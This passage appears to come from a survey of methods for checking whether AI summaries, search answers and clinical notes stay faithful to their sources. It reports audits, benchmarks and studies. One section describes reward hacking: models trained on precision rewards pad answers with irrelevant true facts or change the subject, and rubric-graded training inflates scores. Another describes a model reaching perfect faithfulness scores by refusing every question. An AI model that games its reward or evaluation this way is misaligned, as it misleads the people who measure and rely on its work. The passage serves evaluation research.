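On the news summaries, the whole-response classifier caught 51.7% of the unfaithful ones, and 83.3% of its flags were right. HallDetect caught at least 96%, but only 58% to 64% of its flags were right. It also beat LLM judges that reasoned step by step about the whole response, which had an F1 of 0.589 with Gemma 2 and 0.321 with Llama 3.1. These judges were the same small compressed models that extracted HallDetect's claims, so the result doesn't show that checking claims separately would beat a current frontier judge.

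HallDetect splits the source as well as the response, so part of the gain may come from giving the classifier shorter passages. Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge this and say the most important next experiment is a comparison with MiniCheck.

A checker that flags a response for a single bad claim will predictably have high recall and many false alarms. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 40% of faithful responses with ten claims. On TofuEval, more than three in four of HallDetect's flags were false alarms. That many false alarms may be acceptable when a person reviews every flag and a missed error would be serious.

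The rule is less strict about invented claims than about contradictions. If the source does not mention a claim, both probabilities may be low and the score slightly above zero. If a response has nine claims that score 0.95 and one invented claim that scores 0.05, the geometric mean is 0.71, so HallDetect would pass the response. If it had only one other claim, also scoring 0.95, the mean would be 0.22 and HallDetect would flag the response.

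### Supported claims in a misleading order

Splitting a text into claims can also remove what makes it misleading. Suppose a source says that Mike was violent towards Amy, that she left him, and that she then went out with John. A summary could report the same three events but put the evening with John first, which suggests that it provoked the violence. A grader that checks each event separately will find all three in the source and miss the false order.

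Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built MontageLie, a benchmark of texts that present a source's events in the wrong order. They took 1,303 summaries of novels and television episodes and had GPT-4o-mini split each one into events. A program shuffled the events, and GPT-4o-mini wrote them up as if they had happened in the new order. Two people reviewed 200 of these texts and found that, at every difficulty level, the meaning had changed in at least 96% and the events themselves were intact in at least 98%.

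Difficulty depends on how many pairs of events are in the wrong order. Five events make ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events reverses 10% of them. In the easiest texts, 80% to 90% of the pairs are reversed, and in the hardest, 5% to 15%.

The table shows AUC as a percentage, averaged over four levels of difficulty, where guessing gives 50.

| Grader | What it judges | AUC |
|---|---|---|
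| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | Single claims | 50.5 |
| SummaC, better version | Sentences | 55.9 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole text | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 64.2 |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o-mini | Single claims and their order | 65.3 |

FActScore did no better than guessing. The same model reached 64.2 when it read the whole text, so splitting the text into claims accounts for much of the failure. But whole-text judges also did poorly, and none exceeded 59.2 on the hardest texts. The judges were small or mid-sized models, and a current frontier model might do much better. The misleading texts were written by GPT-4o-mini and may differ from the mistakes that models make unprompted.

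Zheng and colleagues designed DoveScore to restore the missing information. It separates events from lasting facts, such as a person's profession, and checks each against the source. It then puts the supported events in order twice, once according to the source and once according to the output:

DoveScore = α × *S*ₑ × *S*ₒ + (1 − α) × *S*_d

*S*ₑ is the share of events that the source supports, *S*_d is the same share for lasting facts, *S*ₒ is the share of event pairs in the right order, and α is the share of claims that are events. If every claim is a supported event and 10% of the pairs are reversed, the score is 0.9 instead of 1.

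DoveScore beat FActScore by almost 15 points, but it beat the same model reading the whole text by only one point. A language model has to work out the order of events in both the source and the output from long texts, and any mistake it makes can hide a small change. DoveScore also covers only order in time, so it would not penalise a drug-trial summary that leaves out the placebo group.

### When the claim score becomes a reward

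A claim-level score used as a training reward is open to the same kind of reward hacking as the scripts that led models to answer "config". *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used VeriScore to train Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering factual questions. The model had no documents to work from, and VeriScore checked its claims against search results.

A model judged only on precision can score well by saying little, because it is easier to state one correct fact than fifty without a mistake. It can also score well by changing the subject. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes gave his profession, said that few details were available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

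The full reward therefore has three parts. If *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* the number of all claims, it is:

*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ × [1 if the answer beats the reference answer, otherwise 0]

The first part is precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that an answer without claims does not cause a division by zero. The second rewards detail, with smaller gains for each further claim. For the third, an LLM judge decides whether the answer is better than one from the model before training. A response in the wrong format receives −1.

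In a made-up example, one question gets three answers. The short answer has nine claims, all supported. The detailed answer has 50 claims, 42 of them supported. The irrelevant answer has 40 claims, all supported, but about something else. In this example, the judge prefers the short and detailed answers to the reference answer, but not the irrelevant one, and the logarithm is natural.

| Reward | Short | Detailed | Irrelevant |
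|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 1.23 | 1.30 | 1.35 |

The irrelevant answer scores highest on precision alone. Adding the relevance bonus ranks the short answer first, but a large reward for detail ranks the irrelevant answer first again.

The experiments show a similar pattern. The next table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, so a figure below 50% means answers became less helpful.

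| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

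The model trained for precision and detail has the highest precision in the table but the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that it padded its answers with true general statements that had little to do with the question. They trained their main model for precision and relevance, so its 23% increase in supported claims came without any reward for detail.

In this experiment, training for precision alone did not make answers less detailed, although Chen and colleagues note that it did in many earlier studies. The 1 added to the denominator may have helped, because an answer whose only claim is supported scores just 0.5. They also trained the model on examples of careful reasoning before the reinforcement learning, so the gains over the original model do not come from the reward alone.

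The evaluation also used VeriScore, though with different models to extract and verify the claims, and nobody checked the results by hand. Some of the 23-point gain in precision could therefore come from the trained model writing in ways that VeriScore scores highly. The win rates judged by GPT-4o are more independent of the reward, which used the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B as its judge.

Later work changes what the reward counts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question in advance, and adds a reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, groups claims that repeat one another and checks one representative of each group, so four versions of the Longwood House claim would count once. It also gives more weight to claims central to the response, which drops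 FActScore's assumption that all claims matter equally.

Even with these changes, the grader still makes mistakes, and training can exploit those too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with written criteria for medical and scientific answers instead of extracted claims. The grader for one model was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of stronger judges on 76% to 82% of verdicts. The model's reward rose sharply, while the panel's rating of the same answers improved much less and then levelled off. A grader that agreed with the panel 92% of the time reduced the problem, but throughout training the panel still judged some of the criteria it newly marked as met to be unmet.

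## AI search answers: whether the cited page supports the sentence

AI search tools retrieve web pages, write an answer from them and attach links. The linked pages are supposed to support the answer, so they are the source to check it against. A checker such as FActScore, by contrast, has to find its own evidence for each claim.

### What a script can test in a citation

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's purpose. A script can answer much of the first question by requesting the page and recording whether it opens. It can also check whether a quotation appears there word for word.

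In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (an alliance of public broadcasters) and the BBC, journalists found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini had all produced plausible links to pages that did not exist. Gemini also added words to a quotation from a Radio France programme, an error that comparing the quotation with the broadcaster's transcript would reveal.

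A dead link doesn't prove that the tool invented it, because publishers also move and delete pages. Conversely, the Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that people who followed an invented link to its site would think it had removed an article without explanation. A working link may also lead to the wrong place. In a Columbia University study reported by Fortune (2025), AI search tools cited copied versions of articles.

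A cited page can contain the same words as an answer without supporting it. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes a Google answer that said the 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. One cited page contained the words "ending around 10:30 p.m. ET", but they referred to the 2025 ceremony. A script that searched the page for the time would find a match and not detect that the year was wrong.

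### Citation recall and citation precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark, ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation). It splits an answer into sentences and uses an entailment classifier to check whether the cited passages support each one.

Let *C* be the passages that sentence *s* cites. Let φ(*X*, *s*) be 1 if the classifier labels *s* as supported by the passages in *X*, read together, and 0 otherwise.

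- **Citation recall** is 1 for a sentence that has at least one citation and for which φ(*C*, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0. The answer's recall is the average over its sentences.
- **Citation precision** is 1 for a citation *c* if its sentence has a recall of 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0. A citation is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1, so it does not support the sentence alone and the others support it without *c*. The answer's precision is the average over its citations.

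Suppose an answer about the drug trial has two sentences and three citations:

| Sentence | Cited page | Recall of the sentence | Precision of the citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the drug, 40 of 200 patients improved. | A: the trial report, which gives this result | 1 | 1 |
| (same sentence) | B: a price list, which gives only the drug's price | 1 | 0 |
| The drug is approved in Norway. | C: a press release, whose author hopes to see the drug "approved in Norway" | 0 | 0 |

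The answer's citation recall is 1/2 and its citation precision is 1/3, even though all three links could open and page C contains the words "approved in Norway".

Now suppose page A reports only that 40 of the 200 patients in group 1 improved, and page B explains that group 1 received the drug. The two pages support the first sentence together, but neither does alone. Both citations therefore have a precision of 1, and the answer's precision rises to 2/3.

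The classifier matched human annotators on 85.1% of recall judgments and 77.6% of precision judgments. Precision is harder partly because the annotators accepted a citation that gave only partial support if the sentence was well supported overall, while the classifier can't detect partial support.

Citation recall can fall while answers become more correct. When Gao and colleagues gave ChatGPT five retrieved passages to answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", its answers contained 12.0% of the expected claims and had a citation recall of 51.1%. When it answered from memory and software then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, the answers contained 18.6% of the expected claims, but citation recall fell to 15.5%.

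A model can also get high citation scores by copying a retrieved passage and citing it, so ALCE scores correctness and fluency separately. Using the score to choose answers inflates it too. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, picking whichever of four ChatGPT answers had the highest citation recall according to the classifier raised that recall by 8.6 points, but raised human-judged recall by only 4.6.

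### One in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries Google shows above its search results. Petrova (2026) reported on the news site PsyPost that about one in nine of their factual claims lacks support. The figure comes from Xu and colleagues, who ran 55,393 trending US queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received an Overview for 7,583 of them. About half of the queries were about sports.

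Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a model from xAI, split each Overview into claims, with instructions to leave out opinions and advice. It then received the claims together with the text of the cited pages, and gave each claim one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Example | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A page directly supports the claim | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
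| Vague | The pages support it in broader terms or by inference | The 2026 Oscars end around 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages conflict | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film, but another page dates it to 2023 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts the claim | Artemis II orbits the Moon, but the cited page describes only a loop around it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No page addresses the claim | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 | 7.0% |

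The last three labels make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues call unsupported. Of these 10,816 claims, 63% were absent from the cited pages, 24% contradicted a page, and 13% were about a point on which the pages disagreed.

This test is more lenient than ALCE's citation recall. The median Overview cites eight pages, and a claim passes if any of them supports it, even if the link beside the sentence leads to a different page. The study also has no measure like ALCE's citation precision, so irrelevant links don't affect the result.

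Two annotators checked both stages. In 100 Overviews, they judged only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims faulty, but found that the extraction had missed 273 facts, about one in six. In the paper's own example, the Overview lists ESPN first among the channels showing the 2026 NFL Draft, but none of the 13 extracted claims mentions an ESPN broadcast. As with VeriScore, the method doesn't count errors in claims it fails to extract.

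For the second stage, the annotators relabelled 100 verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98 of them. The grader was too generous in both mistakes, one on a claim it labelled "clear" and one on a claim it labelled "vague". This is good evidence that the grader raises few false alarms, but weak evidence about false acceptances. The 20 "clear" verdicts represent 82,933 such verdicts, and one mistake in 20 is compatible with a true error rate from almost zero to 25%. If 5% of the claims that passed should have failed, the share of failed claims would be 15.5% instead of 11.0%, but mistakes that only confuse "clear" with "vague" would not change it.

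The check on absent claims has another weakness, because the annotators compared each verdict with the pages the grader had matched to the claim, and the grader's instructions were to list none for an absent claim. The paper does not explain what the annotators searched in those cases. Unless they searched every cited page, they could not have found support that the grader had overlooked.

The 11.0% rate may also be too high, because Xu and colleagues did not collect text from Facebook, YouTube and other social platforms, which account for 14% of the citations. They calculate that the rate would fall to 5.3% if these pages supported every absent or contradicted claim in the Overviews that cite them. That estimate is too low, since a supporting video doesn't remove a contradiction on another cited page. If the uncollected pages supported only the absent claims in those Overviews, the rate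 would be about 6.7%.

### Pages that change after the answer

Only 48% of claims in the Climate category passed, mainly because many of these queries asked about the weather. The crawler often saved the cited pages hours or days after Google had written the Overview, by which time the forecast had changed. Google also took temperatures and wind speeds from structured weather data rather than the text of the cited pages, so even a copy saved at the same moment might not have contained them.

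School closures caused the same problem. When Xu and colleagues removed 12 Overviews about closures and similar local queries, the share of supported claims in Jobs & Education rose from 76.9% to 87.7%. But these pages have little effect on the overall result. Climate accounts for only 128 Overviews, and if those contain an average number of claims, leaving them all out would lower the overall failure rate from 11.0% to about 10.3%.

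An auditor can avoid most of this problem by saving the cited pages when the tool answers. The auditor can then check the answer against the saved pages to see whether it was faithful when the tool wrote it, and against the live pages to see whether a reader can still verify it. If the saved page supports the answer but the live page doesn't, the page has changed and the tool didn't misread it.

The auditor must also save the answer, because it can change between searches. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) notes that two identical searches seconds apart can produce one accurate answer and one inaccurate one.

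### Why other audits report much higher rates

SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit of medical answers, used an LLM grader, and its developers compared the grader's verdicts with those of doctors. Xu and colleagues cite the audit as finding that 50% to 90% of statements lacked full support, but *When fluency outpaces provenance* describes the finding in terms of fully supported answers. The two measures can differ widely. In the Google study, 11.0% of claims failed, but 58.1% of Overviews had at least one failed claim. If SourceCheckup's range refers to whole answers, the comparable Google figure is 58.1%, which falls within that range.

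The EBU study instead had 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters grade 2,709 answers to 30 news questions, without knowing which assistant had written each one. The answers came from the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025. The journalists found a significant sourcing problem in 31% of all the answers, with rates of 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the rate would be 18%.

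These problems include missing links as well as unfaithful sentences, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no direct link. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to verify, such as crediting a broadcaster while linking to someone else's page. The prompts may have encouraged this, because they asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible.

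In other cases, the cited source does not support the answer. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, but stated that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

The BBC had run a smaller study a few months earlier. Among answers graded by its own journalists, the share with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in that study to 37% in the larger one. When it published the larger study, the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025).

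A third audit, by the start-up Oumi for the *New York Times*, tested AI Overviews on 4,326 searches. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 85% of answers were correct with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. But among the correct answers, the share that could not be verified from the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that answers both correct and verifiable fell from 54% of searches to 40%. Correctness and support moved in opposite directions, as they did when ChatGPT answered from memory. TechSpot gives the same 37% and 56% as shares of all searches, which would be a different result.

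The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports that Google objected to Oumi's use of questions from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark with some wrong reference answers, and to its use of one AI model to grade another. Wrong reference answers mainly affect the accuracy figures, because testing support means comparing an answer with its linked pages. Grading mistakes could affect both the accuracy and support figures.

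The table shows why these rates don't form a ranking:

| Audit | Unit | What counts as a failure | Questions | Grader | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Claim | The cited pages do not address it, contradict it or conflict | Trending US searches | LLM | 11.0% |
| SourceCheckup | Answer or statement, depending on the account | Not fully supported | Medical | LLM | 50–90% |
| EBU | Answer | A significant sourcing problem, including no direct link | News | Journalists | 31% |
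| Oumi | Correct answer | The linked pages do not verify it | SimpleQA | LLM | 56% |

Even within one study, changing the unit or the threshold changes the rate a lot. The Google verdicts give 2.7% if only contradicted claims count, 11.0% by the published rule, 15.4% if "vague" claims also fail, and 58.1% if one failed claim fails the whole Overview. In the EBU data, counting minor sourcing problems as well as significant ones raises the rate from 31% to 56%. The 56% matches Oumi's figure only by coincidence.

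The failure rate also depends on which questions are asked. In the Google study, 5.2% of health claims failed, less than half the overall rate. A fair comparison would ask every tool the same questions in the same week and have one grader apply the same rule to all the answers.

### Citations in long research reports

Research agents search the web repeatedly, then write a report that may cite dozens of pages. DeepTRACE, a 2025 audit of AI search tools and research agents, found that the agents cited more thoroughly but still produced "large fractions of unsupported claims". BroBible's *Study* quotes the researchers' conclusion that adding sources or length does not reliably improve support. Some systems also listed sources they never cited in the text.

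In one answer in the EBU study, Perplexity listed 19 links about the Myanmar earthquake but referred to only three of them. ALCE's citation precision would not count the other 16, because it averages only over citations attached to a sentence. A script can easily calculate the share of listed sources that the text uses, here 3 of 19.

Citation recall can also count a supported conclusion as unsupported. Suppose a report cites one page for the drug group's results and another for the placebo group's, then ends with "The drug worked little better than placebo." The last sentence follows from the two before it, but its recall is 0 because it has no citation of its own. A grader should check such a sentence against the pages cited for the statements it draws on.

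If 11% of claims fail, as in the Google study, a report with 200 claims will contain about 22 failures. Links beside each sentence make finding them less work. If each claim links to one of 40 cited pages, checking the report takes 200 comparisons instead of the 8,000 needed to check every claim against every page.

### Pages that are themselves wrong

A sentence can be supported by its cited page and still be false. TechSpot reports that a BBC journalist published a blog post containing false information, which Google later repeated. *New sources of inaccuracy* describes an AI Overview that presented as fact an April Fool's article about microscopic bees powering computers. Both answers could pass a citation recall check, because the cited pages contain the claims.

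Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* gives four examples in which Google's AI Overviews repeated false claims circulating on social media. A Google spokesperson said the image search had found posts pairing the pictures with false information, which then informed the Overviews. In such cases, a more faithful summary would not help, and the tool needs better sources or a second source to check them against.

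A page can also contradict itself. In Oumi's audit, one cited Wikipedia page gave the founding year of the Bob Marley Museum as both 1986 and 1987, according to The Star. A grader that stops at the first supporting sentence would accept either year, so graders have to check the rest of the page for contradictions.

Citing more reputable sites is only a partial remedy. Xu and colleagues rated sites from 0 to 1 on a credibility index, where the index covered them. The sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.645 for the ordinary results on the same pages. But the credibility of an Overview's sources barely correlated with the share of its claims that they supported (*r* = 0.045).

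A rating for a whole site also doesn't show which of its pages are unsuitable as sources. Radio France is an established public broadcaster, but one page Perplexity cited from it was a satirical column about Tesla drivers. Perplexity repeated the column's claim that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can provoke hostility, without mentioning that the column was satire.

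## Clinical and event summaries: errors of omission

A doctor who takes over a patient often reads a summary instead of the full record. If the summary leaves out an allergy, the doctor has no reason to look for one. Graders that check an output claim by claim can't catch this omission, because they only test facts that the output mentions. Finding omissions requires a second check, which starts from the facts in the source and looks for them in the output.

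### Support and coverage on one patient record

Suppose the source is this record: "Mrs Berg, 72, came in with pneumonia. She is allergic to penicillin. She took doxycycline, an antibiotic, for five days. Her kidney function fell, so we stopped her ibuprofen. She needs a blood test in one week."

The table below gives the support (the share of claims that follow from the record) and the coverage of four summaries. The family doctor who will look after Mrs Berg considers five facts essential: the pneumonia, the allergy, the five days of doxycycline, the decision to stop ibuprofen because of her kidneys, and the blood test.

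| Summary | Support | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs Berg had pneumonia and took doxycycline for five days. | 2 of 2 | 2 of 5 |
| Mrs Berg had pneumonia and took doxycycline for five days. She has no known allergies. | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Mrs Berg had pneumonia and took doxycycline for seven days. She is allergic to penicillin. Doctors stopped her ibuprofen because her kidney function fell. She needs a blood test in one week. | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
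| Mrs Berg received treatment. | 1 of 1 | 0 of 5 |

A check that rejects any unsupported claim would pass the first and last summaries. It would reject the second, because the record contradicts the sentence about allergies, and the third, which is the most useful to the doctor. Yet a doctor who reads the first summary could prescribe penicillin just as easily as one who reads the second.

No script can determine which facts are essential, because that depends on the reader. A family doctor needs to know about a blood test they have to arrange, but a physiotherapist could do without it. Someone who knows what the reader will do with the summary should therefore write the list of essential facts, and do so before seeing the output, so that it can't influence their choices. A language model can draft the list, but if it overlooks an allergy, nobody will check whether the summary mentions it.

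Coverage also gives every listed fact the same weight. A summary that omits only the allergy scores 4 out of 5, the same as one that omits only the doxycycline. A hospital can require certain facts, such as the allergy, and fail any summary that omits one, whatever its score.

*MemLife* (2026), which describes a system that keeps written memories of first-person video, checks both whether the memories cover what the video shows and whether the video supports them. To measure coverage, an LLM judge receives one fact about a 30-second segment and decides whether the written memory states or implies it. A vaguer statement doesn't count. In a separate step, a model compares the memory with the video and deletes or weakens whatever the video does not support. Under its instructions, a vague, brief or incomplete memory "is still supported". This step can improve support but can't raise coverage,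 because it adds nothing to the memory.

### Refusing every question

An output that makes no claims passes a check for unsupported claims. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) show in *Not All Needles Are Found* how this can distort a benchmark. They inserted invented facts into long texts made from Balzac's novels and gave four models 30 questions about each text. Some questions were about a stated fact, some required an inference, and some were about information missing from the text. The faithfulness score is based on the last kind, for which the right answer is that the text doesn't mention the information.

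The models answered under two prompts. The stricter one added "Don't make it up" and an instruction to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" when the information was absent. A model that gives this reply to every question scores 100% for faithfulness and 0% for everything else. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, got these scores in three of nine tests in which the facts were scattered through a text of the maximum length it accepts. The table shows one of these three tests, along with GPT-5-mini's averages over 100 tests in which all the facts were in one paragraph.

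| Position of the facts | Prompt | Stated facts | Inferences | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered around the middle | Standard | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Scattered around the middle | Stricter | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| In one paragraph | Standard | 96.4% | 95.8% | 74.1% |
| In one paragraph | Stricter | 90.3% | 92.1% | 89.8% |

Each percentage for scattered facts is based on only ten questions. In another of the three tests, GPT-5-mini also scored 0%, 0% and 100% under the standard prompt, so the stricter wording isn't the only cause. A strict prompt also doesn't always make a model miss many more facts. When the facts were in one paragraph, it raised DeepSeek-V3.2's faithfulness from 86.7% to 91.2%, while the share of stated facts the model found fell only from 99.4% to 98.7%.

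Some of these refusals are unfaithful under the definition used here. "Not mentioned in the text" is a claim about the source, and it is false whenever the fact is there. "I can't answer that" would pass because it makes no claim about the source. The benchmark's faithfulness score doesn't catch these false refusals because it covers only questions whose answers are absent from the source. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili therefore recommend reading faithfulness only alongside the share of facts found. FACTS Grounding's disqualification of evasive answers and Vectara's answer rate serve the same purpose.

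### Checking a summary against the patient's record

Clinical summaries are harder to check than Balzac quizzes because there is no answer key, and the evidence for one claim may be spread over many notes. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) automates the support check with much the same steps as FActScore, but uses the patient's notes as the source. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, also splits the notes into facts, and a search retrieves up to 50 of them for each claim or sentence being checked. Llama then labels the claim or sentence "supported", "not supported" (contradicted or only partly supported) or "not addressed" (not mentioned in the notes).

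In one example, a summary stated that a 77-year-old man needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The nursing notes showed that doctors had inserted it for a procedure, so VeriFact labelled the claim "not supported". VeriFact accepted 27 of the summary's 30 claims.

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact with the records of 100 intensive-care patients. Each patient had one summary by a clinician and one by Llama. Three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 claims and sentences, and a majority vote settled the final label, with further review where needed. The table gives the results for Llama's summaries.

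| Unit | VeriFact's agreement with the final labels | Clinicians' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |

VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician by 8 points for sentences but only 0.3 for claims. The paper's abstract mixes the two units, comparing VeriFact's 92.7% for sentences with the average clinician's 88.5% for claims.

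Even the matched comparison favors VeriFact, because it is easier to agree with a carefully settled label than with another clinician, who can also make mistakes. Two clinicians who are each right 92% of the time and make independent mistakes agree only about 85% of the time. By this calculation, a typical clinician was about as accurate as VeriFact on sentences and more accurate on claims, at about 94% compared with VeriFact's 88.8%. These estimates are too high if clinicians tend to make the same mistakes, but VeriFact's figures may also be too high because they come from the best of several settings tested on the same data.

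Clinicians disagreed most about which claims were unsupported. When at least one of the three had labelled a claim in Llama's summaries "not supported", their average agreement was 34.0%. Selecting these claims lowers the figure because it excludes every claim that all three accepted, but agreement would still have been high if the clinicians had usually flagged the same claims. Agreement is about one-third when two clinicians give the same label and the third gives a different one. The final labels are therefore least certain for unsupported claims, which a checker most needs to catch.

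VeriFact also treats everything in the record as true, including errors that clinicians have copied from one note to the next. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect omissions. Llama's summaries had a median length of 164 words, compared with 334 for the clinicians'. The clinicians had talked to patients and read notes from outside the dataset, so their summaries contained many statements that the available notes did not support. The shorter summaries do better on a support check, even if the next doctor would learn more from the longer ones.

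### A summary tool in seven hospitals

Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises a medRxiv preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues. They evaluated Epic IP Insights, a generative AI tool in the patient-record software of a seven-hospital health system. They reviewed 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters.

Like VeriFact, the researchers' detector splits a summary into claims and checks each one. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared its verdicts with physicians' on five more, and ran it on the remaining 671, where it flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 claims as hallucinated.

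The "twelve percent" in the headline is a share of claims, not of summaries or the times a doctor uses the tool. The average summary had about 60 claims, and the detector flagged about seven of them, so the share of summaries with at least one flagged claim is probably much higher than 12%.

Yesil Science calls the flagged claims fabricated, but some may be distortions of real facts, and others may be faithful claims that the detector wrongly flagged. Physicians checked five summaries and agreed with the detector on 286 of 295 claims (96.95%). If the detector is wrong equally often elsewhere, the true hallucination rate is between about 9% and 15%. Five summaries are a weak basis for that assumption because mistakes may cluster in certain records. Even a detector that flagged nothing would agree with the physicians on 88% of claims if 12% were hallucinated.

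The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes, or about 12 out of 200. This figure doesn't measure how many essential facts the summaries omitted, although Yesil Science describes it as cherry-picking. Hospital notes repeat one another, and a good admission note may contain most of what the next doctor needs. But an allergy could appear only in a note the tool didn't use. To measure omissions, someone would have to list the essential facts for a sample of patients and look for them in the summaries.

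Summaries that the tool regenerated are better evidence of a coverage problem. Only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning. In the rest, the two versions differed in what they included or in what they said about it. Unless the record had changed between versions, what the doctor learned depended partly on chance. Both versions can pass a support check even if each omits something different.

Clinicians are the last check on these summaries. In the researchers' survey, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% were comfortable relying on its output with little verification. The clinicians who labelled the VeriFact data took about 2.4 minutes per label. At that pace, checking every claim in a 60-claim summary would take almost two and a half hours, not including any time spent looking for missing facts.

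### Accident summaries that leave out the accident

Summaries can also omit the main event of a short source. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, asked AI models to summarise short videos of a car accident, and most of the summaries left out the accident.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes the two 25-second animated clips. In both, a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and walks over to the driver. The clips are nearly identical, but one junction has a stop sign and the other a yield sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised each clip five times. The prompt asked for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words, without speculation or invented facts.

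Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries omitted 51.6% of the details the researchers considered central. An average like this doesn't show which details are missing, so a summary could omit only the collision and still have high coverage.

A script could confirm that a summary has 300 words, but the longer summaries still omitted the collision. The extra length may even have encouraged padding, since 60% of the summaries added things that were not in the video, such as extra pedestrians and vehicles. Minor inaccuracies appeared in 90%, so a strict support check would have rejected most of the summaries. Correcting or deleting every false statement would still have left the collision out.

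According to one summary, the pedestrian moved slightly but did not enter the road. The model apparently misread the video rather than leaving out the collision as unimportant. Prompting for the most important event would not fix such an error, because the model can't report what it has not detected.

Two similar clips, two models and one prompt can't show how often AI video summaries omit the main event. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is also a small and fairly old model. But the task was simple, and both models had clear instructions to be factual.

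### Grading from memory

According to SmarterArticles, police officers in several American states file reports that software has drafted from body-camera audio. An officer who was at the event might be able to correct the draft from memory. Sim and colleagues tested how a summary affects a witness's memory of an event.

Participants watched one of the two clips. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it and answered 12 two-choice questions about the video. For the misleading version, the researchers edited AI-generated summaries so that people who had seen a stop sign read about a yield sign, and vice versa. After attention checks, 328 participants remained.

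Among participants who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% correctly identified the sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one. When asked whether it was day or night, 96.6% answered correctly, so participants had not forgotten the whole video.

Some participants may never have noticed the sign and trusted the text, so the gap doesn't show how far the summary changed anyone's memory. The accurate summary could also have told people the right answer, so 83.6% is not a measure of unaided memory. But more than half of the people who read the wrong sign in the summary reported it, and a grader who did the same would pass the error, whether the text had replaced a memory or supplied a missing one.

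Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that the effect on memory was the same whether participants believed an AI or a person had written the summary. Trust in AI and familiarity with it made no difference either.

Timing also works against graders who work from memory, because they read the summary immediately before judging it. The experiment follows a 1978 study by the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns, in which 1,242 people saw slides of a similar accident. According to SmarterArticles, misleading information did more damage when people received it just before the memory test than right after the event.
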